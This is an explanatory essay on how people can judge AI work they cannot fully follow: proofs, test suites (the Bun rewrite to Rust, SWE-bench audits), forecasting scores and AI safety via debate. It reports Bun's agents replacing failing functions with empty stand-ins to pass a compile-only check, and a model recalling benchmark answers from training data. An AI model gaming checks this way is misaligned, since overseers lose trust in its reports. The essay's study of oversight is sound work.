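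Conrad has a point that authors who get full credit for proofs they can't explain have less reason to spend months explaining them. But withholding a certified proof until its author understood it would have kept everyone else from working on it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo circulated a draft explanation within two days.

The value of a certificate therefore depends on what the person approving it needs. A researcher whose theorem begins "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions" can now delete the assumption without reading Alpöge's code. But researchers who hoped for ideas to use on other problems, Maynard among them, have gained very little so far. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and "we really wanted to know why it was true", he said.

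The Clay institute requires more than a certificate before it pays. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. On 22 November, a day after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

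## A software change judged by its tests

Large software projects already work by veto. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request on GitHub, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, merges it into the program or refuses it. Before the maintainer reads the change, servers usually run the project's tests. A test is a short program that gives the software one input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Most tests run in a fraction of a second, and the person relying on the result doesn't have to understand the code.

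A test only covers the input somebody chose, whereas a proof that a function works covers every input. Suppose a programmer needs a function that recognises leap years and writes "yes, if the year is divisible by 4". A tester could try every year from 1901 to 2099 and get 199 correct answers. The function is still wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 is a leap year but 1900 and 2100 are not. A single test for 2100 would have caught the mistake, but only someone who already knew the century rule would think of writing it.

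### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Bun is a program for running software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it or released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects code with these mistakes unless the programmer has marked it "unsafe".

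Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun's code well would need about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig. Instead, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and they finished in 11 days for about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released.

Conditions were close to ideal for relying on tests. The specification was simple, since the new program had to do whatever the old one did. The existing tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On Linux there were 60,624 of them, making about 1.39 million comparisons. When the agents first ran the suite on the project's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and on 14 May 2026 everything passed on all six platforms. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted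 a test, and he checked that the tests were really running before he merged the change.

Earlier, when the agents were told to get every part of the program to compile and nothing else was checked, they replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner had other copies of Claude reviewing the work, and he told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The agents stopped using stand-ins within a few hours.

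The new version passed all the tests, but Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards. All have since been fixed. One came from a difference between the two languages. Zig's "assert" command always runs the code inside it, but the Rust command that the agents used in its place is left out of the version that users get, along with the code inside it. In one case, that code registered a file for live updating. Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

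The tests had also missed bugs in the Zig version. Sumner counts 128 in its last release that the Rust version fixes. One leaked about 3 MB of memory every time Bun packaged a project, so a server that did this thousands of times would eventually run out.

Sumner treated merging as a smaller commitment than releasing. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and started fuzzing the parsers, the parts of Bun that read files. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes. Anthropic had put the new version into Claude Code on 17 June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this on 19 July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. The latest numbered release of Bun was still the Zig version. Sumner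 reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch, which is decent evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work.

### How often tests misjudge a change

Benchmarks for AI programming give some idea of how often tests are wrong, because they judge changes by tests alone. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a real bug report or request that the project has since resolved. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and proposes a change. It succeeds if the change passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. The rest passed both before and after, and are there to check that the change breaks nothing else.

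*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't call for. For example, one problem asked for a diagram tool to read a certain kind of annotation, but the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

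These findings all concern false rejections. The audit could reveal little about false passes because OpenAI sampled problems that o3 kept failing. Models tend to pass problems whose tests are too lenient, so such problems would rarely appear in the sample.

OpenAI also found that the leading models it tried had seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes in its reasoning. A maintainer deciding whether to merge that change would have no reason to care how the model knew the name. But someone using the score to decide whether to trust the model with new work would be misled, because the model can't recall release notes for new bugs.

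OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Over eight months, the share of the 731 public problems that the best models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of those problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged problems and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

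This time the reviewers did look for false passes. The agents and the researcher put 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 problems, in a category for tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers put 9.4% in it, about 69 problems. The true figure may be higher, since neither group examined the 445 problems that the filter had not flagged. The other categories were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, which mostly lead to false rejections.

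OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models fail because of bad tests. But the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable, for much the same reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

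### Would the maintainers accept it?

A test suite stands in for the maintainer's decision, so one way to measure false passes is to ask maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

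Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, scored 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

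Some of the refused changes were false passes by any standard, because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These were false passes only if the goal was code that the project wants to keep, not just a fix for the reported problem.

The study probably understates what the models could do with help. They had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

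METR also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a change worth accepting. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, which is the share of problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, among those its model kept failing. A change that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR's sample is small, too, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

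### Twice as many changes to review

Maintainers can catch what the tests miss only if they have time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the pull requests also got longer. The researchers attribute only part of the rise to AI. Their preferred estimate is that it increased a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

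The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also looked less closely at what they did review. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half got an approval with no comment.

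As far as the company's records show, quality held up. The company merged about the same share of changes as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality when review has become more lenient. The pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written may also have been the safer ones.

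Public projects show something similar, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* found that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Projects also approved AI-assisted pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 2,135 public repositories from AI developers and AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

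Reviewing code may still be much easier than writing it by hand was, but AI systems now write code faster than a person can review it. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read the million lines that the agents added to Bun in 11 days. Sumner read many of those lines himself, comparing the Zig and the Rust side by side, but he mostly checked that the reviewing agents were catching the differences. So he was approving a process, and relying on tests and other copies of the same model to check the rest.

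### What happens when the proposer keeps trying

A proposer that can run the tests itself can keep changing its program until they pass. Suppose that every program it writes is wrong, and that each has a chance f of passing anyway. One program fails with probability 1 − f. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

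If a bad program has a 1% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one bad program passes is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A person who writes one version a day needs more than three months to make 100 attempts, while a group of AI agents might need an afternoon.

Real proposers also write some correct programs. Suppose correct programs always pass the tests, wrong ones pass 1% of the time, and the proposer submits the first program that passes. The chance that the submitted program is wrong then depends on how often the proposer writes a correct one.

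| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that the first program to pass is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

In the third row, 100 of the 10,000 attempts are correct and pass, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong attempts also pass. The same test is therefore reliable on tasks the proposer finds easy, but on tasks it almost always fails, a passing change is about as likely to be wrong as right. A veto holder who sees only the final version can't tell which kind of task it was, so it helps to ask how many attempts there were.

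A second set of tests, which the proposer never sees, also helps. If a wrong program passes each set 1% of the time, and passing one makes it no more likely to pass the other, it passes both 0.01% of the time. Over 100 wrong attempts, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63% with one set to about 1% with two. This works only as long as the second set stays secret, because a proposer that learns the result each time can keep trying against both sets.

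The assumption that attempts are independent can fail in either direction. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains less from extra attempts, and one that reads the error messages and adjusts may gain more. The value of f also varies from fault to fault. The code from Bun's agents had to pass more than a million comparisons, so a fault that affected any of them was unlikely to get through. The limit on file names affected none of the comparisons, so it passed every time. For a false theorem in Lean, f is close to zero, so repeated attempts hardly help.

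### Proving that software works

Programmers can use formal verification, in Lean or with tools made for software, to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. This works well once somebody has supplied the right specification. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes part of the advantage of verifying over generating precise by comparing two kinds of tool. An analyser takes a program and must produce a true claim about it, such as "the output is always between 1 and 5". A verifier takes the program and the claim, and answers "true" or "don't know".

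Anyone with an analyser can use it as a verifier by running it and checking whether the claim it finds implies the one in question. A verifier can be turned into an analyser if there are only finitely many claims to consider, because one can try it on each claim and combine those it confirms. Cousot and colleagues proved that when there are infinitely many, no general method turns a verifier into an equally powerful analyser, and in that sense checking a claim is easier than finding one.

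They also proved a version of Rice's theorem. For claims about a program's outputs, no verifier can confirm every true claim and never confirm a false one, unless each claim holds for all programs or for none. A verifier that never gives a false pass must therefore return "don't know" for some correct programs. A veto holder can send those back, just as it can send back programs that may or may not halt.

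The specification is harder to get right. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. It is then complete, and much shorter than most sorting programs.

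Few programs can be described so briefly. A full specification of Bun would have to define what thousands of functions do with every input, including how they copy the quirks of the older programs it replaces. Writing it could easily take as much work as writing the code, and mistakes in it would be about as hard to spot. A programmer who doesn't know the century rule will put "divisible by 4" in the specification too, and the verifier will correctly confirm that the faulty leap-year function meets it.

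Some specifications are worth writing because they apply to almost every program. "Never use memory after releasing it" is one, and Rust's compiler enforces it in ordinary Rust code without the programmer restating it. This enforcement is a large part of what Sumner wanted from the move to Rust. In code marked unsafe, which makes up about 4% of the new Bun, the programmer is responsible for following the rule. The compiler also doesn't check whether the program does what users want.

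### Security holes and code nobody can maintain

Ordinary tests are particularly bad at finding security holes, because an attacker picks the input. Suppose a login function lets in anyone who enters one particular eight-byte sequence. There are 2^64 such sequences, so a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. A programmer could plant this back door in a line or two, and the function would still pass every test of normal logins. Someone reading the code might notice the line at once, so the growing share of changes that nobody reads is worrying. Fuzzers can do better than random testing by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code and varying them, but they mostly look for crashes, which this back door wouldn't cause.

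Tests don't reveal poor maintainability, because two programs that do the same thing pass the same tests even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that the next programmer will be afraid to change it. The problem usually appears only when someone needs to change the code, perhaps a year later. Sumner tried to avoid it by keeping the Rust code so close to the Zig that anyone who knew the old version could follow the new one. He et al. looked for signs of trouble after a merge by checking whether the author of an AI-written change was more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 14 days, and found no difference.

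## A forecast scored against what happened

Someone who knows no meteorology can still judge a weather forecaster by their record. If it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gave rain a 70% chance, and the same holds for 20% and 90%, the forecasts deserve some trust, however they were made. A veto holder can judge any forecaster this way, including an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow. But a veto holder can score a forecast only after the event, whereas a mathematician can check a Lean proof before accepting it. To rely on a new forecast, the veto holder has to assume that it is like the earlier ones.

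### The Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 24% of days, a forecaster who says 24% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that rewards both calibration and distinguishing days when an event happens from days when it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − o)² averaged over all the forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

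The forecaster who always says 24% gets an average score of 0.1824. A second forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 80 days, 8 of which are rainy. This forecaster is also calibrated, but gets an average score of (16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.81 + 72 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.104.

The score also gives forecasters no reason to lie. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q but reports p expects a score of

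q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It penalizes overconfidence about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.9801 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

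Forecasters who choose their own questions can score well under either rule by picking easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A fair comparison therefore uses the same questions for every forecaster or adjusts for their difficulty.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

The best-known human benchmark is the superforecasters, the top performers in a project that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

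Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and half from databases of things like share prices. It reports scores as 100 × (1 − √Brier), after adjusting for difficulty, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. On the market questions, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The institute's test of whether Cassi was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for detecting a difference. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

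The 39 superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and their scores are based on 57 market questions and 521 database questions. The AI systems answered later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although experiments had found that teams do better. It also pointed out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

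A forecaster can score well by copying a good market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a system that returned the price it was given would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. A veto holder who already has the market price would learn nothing from such a model and would do slightly better using the price alone.

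Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, which cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since 2024. The scoring rule is logarithmic, and a score of zero is a draw, while a negative score means the professionals did better.

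| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they put 57% on the right answer and the professionals put 70%. They would score −0.26 if they put 69.8% on it against the same 70%. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and Metaculus gave an uncertainty range of −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be ahead. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

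On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hundreds of people and bots enter the cup, but it has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* pointed out. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a competing company compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. Metaculus's contest between teams is better evidence, and it suggests a draw.

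For questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are probably about as good as the best people, and much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so a veto holder could afford one on every proposal.

### Rare disasters

Suppose an adviser tells a regulator that each of 50 proposed chemical plants has a 1% chance of a serious accident. If accidents at different plants are independent and the adviser is right, the chance that none of the 50 has one is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the true figure is 5%, the chance is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Fifty plants without an accident are therefore decent evidence for the 1% forecast, but they don't rule out that the adviser understated the risk fivefold.

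One plant's safe operation is almost no evidence about whether the risk of an explosion is 1% or 5%. A regulator who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely should be only 51% confident in the 1% figure after seeing one plant run safely. An explosion would tell the regulator much more, since it is five times as likely under the 5% figure, but by then the damage would be done.

Even on the Brier score, the wrong adviser can do better. Suppose a second adviser correctly says 5% for every plant. For each safe plant, the first adviser scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025. For each accident, they score 0.9801 and 0.9025. The second adviser does better overall only if at least two of the 50 plants have accidents, so there is a 28% chance that the first adviser, who underestimated the danger, has the better record.

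Large decisions don't come in batches of 50. A veto holder can pool different decisions to get a longer record, but forecast errors are often correlated, and 50 forecasts that share a mistaken assumption are closer to one test than to 50. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. A single miss on a 5% forecast proves little, but top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and some experts think these misses should count as one big failure with a common cause.

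### Forecasts years ahead

A veto holder often cares about what a proposal will do in ten years, but almost all forecasting records cover months. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The predictions were often only slightly better than chance and usually worse than simple extrapolation, especially three to five years out. Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

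In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored judgments that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the risk of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, the researchers chose things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods on the topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

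So some foresight lasted for decades, in one field and among people who knew it well. The evidence is thin, though, because so few countries acquire nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against histories that might have happened, the specialists' lead grew in a history where Iran had nuclear weapons and disappeared in one with a nuclear war. Expecting similar accuracy about subjects that change faster, such as economies or technologies, would also be a mistake.

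Many older long-range forecasts can't be scored. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for some to score, it found that they were often too vague to be right or wrong. In other cases, the agency that measured the forecast quantity may have stopped doing so reliably.

A veto holder might instead check long-range forecasters on their short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The two groups disagreed widely about the distant future. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate, so the results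 did not show which group's long-range forecasts to believe.

AI forecasters have no long-range record, because competent ones are too new. Companies can test decades of forecasts in an afternoon by giving a model old data and asking it to predict something that has already happened. But the model's training data may include the outcome, and GPT-5.2's recall of release notes in the SWE-bench tests shows how hard that is to rule out.

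### What would happen if the policy went ahead

A veto holder needs two forecasts, one of what will happen if it approves a proposal and one of what will happen if it refuses. Only the forecast for the choice it makes can be scored against what happened. If an adviser predicts disaster for every proposal and the veto holder always obeys, those predictions are never tested. Even when the veto holder approves a proposal, someone still has to estimate how things would have gone without it.

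The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to make these paired forecasts and set policy, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on its future value in two markets for each proposed policy. Bets in one market would count only if the government adopted the policy, bets in the other would count only if it didn't, and the organisers would refund the bets that didn't count. If the price in the first market were clearly higher, the policy would become law. Nobody would have to follow the traders' reasoning, because traders who were usually wrong would lose money.

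Critics object that the prices can reflect why a government adopts a policy as well as what the policy does. Suppose a stimulus always adds 1 percentage point to economic growth. Without it, growth will be −2% if the economy is weak and 3% if it is strong, and traders think the two are equally likely. The government has better information than the traders, and it adopts the stimulus in 90% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones.

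If the government adopts the stimulus, the economy is weak with probability 90%, so traders expect growth of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5%. If it doesn't, they expect 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.5%. Both prices are correct, and traders who bet on them will break even. But anyone who reads the gap as the effect of the stimulus will conclude that it lowers growth by 3 points, when it raises growth by 1.

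The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight called this a fundamental flaw in Hanson's scheme. Hanson answered that it is a minor one, because it arises only if the people deciding know something that traders don't. If the market price decides, as he proposed, traders learn nothing from a policy's adoption. Officials with private information could also trade on it, which would move the prices before the decision. And the government could randomly refuse a small share of the policies it was about to approve. In the stimulus example, traders would expect growth of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.5% after a random refusal and −0.5% after adoption, and the difference is the true effect.

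These replies work for the scheme Hanson designed. They help less with an ordinary veto holder, who can refuse whatever the price is and usually has private reasons for doing so. Random refusals would fix that, but each one blocks a policy the veto holder thought was good. If they happen 5% of the time, the organisers will refund 95% of the bets in the market on refusal, so traders have little reason to research it. A government that will make a certain kind of decision only once may not want to risk a random refusal.

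Forecasters can also separate the cases themselves. They might forecast growth of −1% with the stimulus and −2% without it in a weak economy, and 4% with it and 3% without it in a strong one. Both comparisons correctly show that the stimulus raises growth by one percentage point. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but easy for an AI. The method only works for factors that somebody thinks to include. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company is trying something like this, but that there are no studies yet of how well it works. It also reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

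The Forecasting Research Institute is testing conditional and causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can see what would have happened otherwise. It is an open question whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to real policies.

### Checking forecasts against one another

Some errors in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used the size of such guaranteed profits to measure how badly a set of forecasts contradicts itself.

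They used ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second, so a forecaster who gives a war a 10% chance by 2031 and an 8% chance by 2036 has made a mistake. The probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability that both happen. This last rule covers conditional forecasts, including those about policies that a veto holder later refuses.

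Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, such as the one about conditional probabilities, but weak for others. They then built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program targeted, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. A consistency score may help to pick out a good forecaster from several that weren't optimized for it, but it would be a poor training target for a proposer.

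Very bad forecasters can satisfy most or all of the ten rules. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies seven. They fail the rule about conditional probabilities, for example, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A forecaster who answers every question according to the plot of one carefully written novel, giving 100% to whatever happens in it and 0% to whatever doesn't, satisfies all ten. So does the adviser who gives every chemical plant a 1% chance of an accident, provided the adviser also gives each plant a 99% chance of no accident and handles combinations of plants correctly.

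## An argument between experts before a less able judge

A veto holder often has to decide before anyone can score a forecast, but can also hear from a second expert whose job is to attack the first one's proposal. In court, a judge who knows no engineering may hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed, and each has a reason to look for the weakest step in the other's account. The judge then only has to decide whether that step is sound, which can be much easier than working out why the bridge fell.

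In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two able AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less able judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a long change to a program, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends the function by going through it line by line. The critic picks one line, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), and claims that the library behaves differently. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different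 version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

### A debate about counting primes

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 and Bob disputes it. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't want to test every number below 1,024.

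The judge asks Alice to split her count between the numbers from 0 to 511 and those from 512 to 1,023. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. Suppose she correctly gives 97 for the lower half but gives 76 for the upper half, which has only 75. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
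|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to maintain that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and rules for Bob. In the whole debate, the judge has checked ten sums and tested whether one number is prime.

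If Alice had hidden the extra prime in a different half, Bob would have disputed that half instead. If she had said 172 and given true figures throughout, then whichever halves Bob disputed, he would have ended up at a true claim. So the procedure also protects a truthful Alice from a lying Bob. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the numbers below 2^100 (about 10^30 of them) would take 100 rounds. The judge's work hardly grows, but the debaters still have to know the right counts.

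### The theorem and its assumptions

A single proposer can convince a quick judge of a true answer to any question in NP by handing over a certificate. Adding an opponent extends this to questions with no known certificate, such as whether Helsgaun's round trip through Sweden is the shortest. Alice presents the trip, Bob wins if he can present a shorter one, and the judge only adds up the legs. If Bob can find a shorter trip whenever one exists, his failure shows that Alice's is the shortest. The judge avoids the long computation that the proof took, but relies completely on Bob's ability to search.

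Longer debates can settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. For each problem in PSPACE, a judge that runs in polynomial time can reach the right verdict after a debate with polynomially many statements, if both debaters play as well as possible.

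That last condition is hard to meet, because playing as well as possible may take an astronomical amount of computing. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies the rules without mistakes and that one debater wins only if the other loses. If both gained from deceiving the judge, neither would point out the other's lies.

For human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle. They worry that people may cling to a false belief even after a debater refutes it, or lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. They acknowledge that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous.

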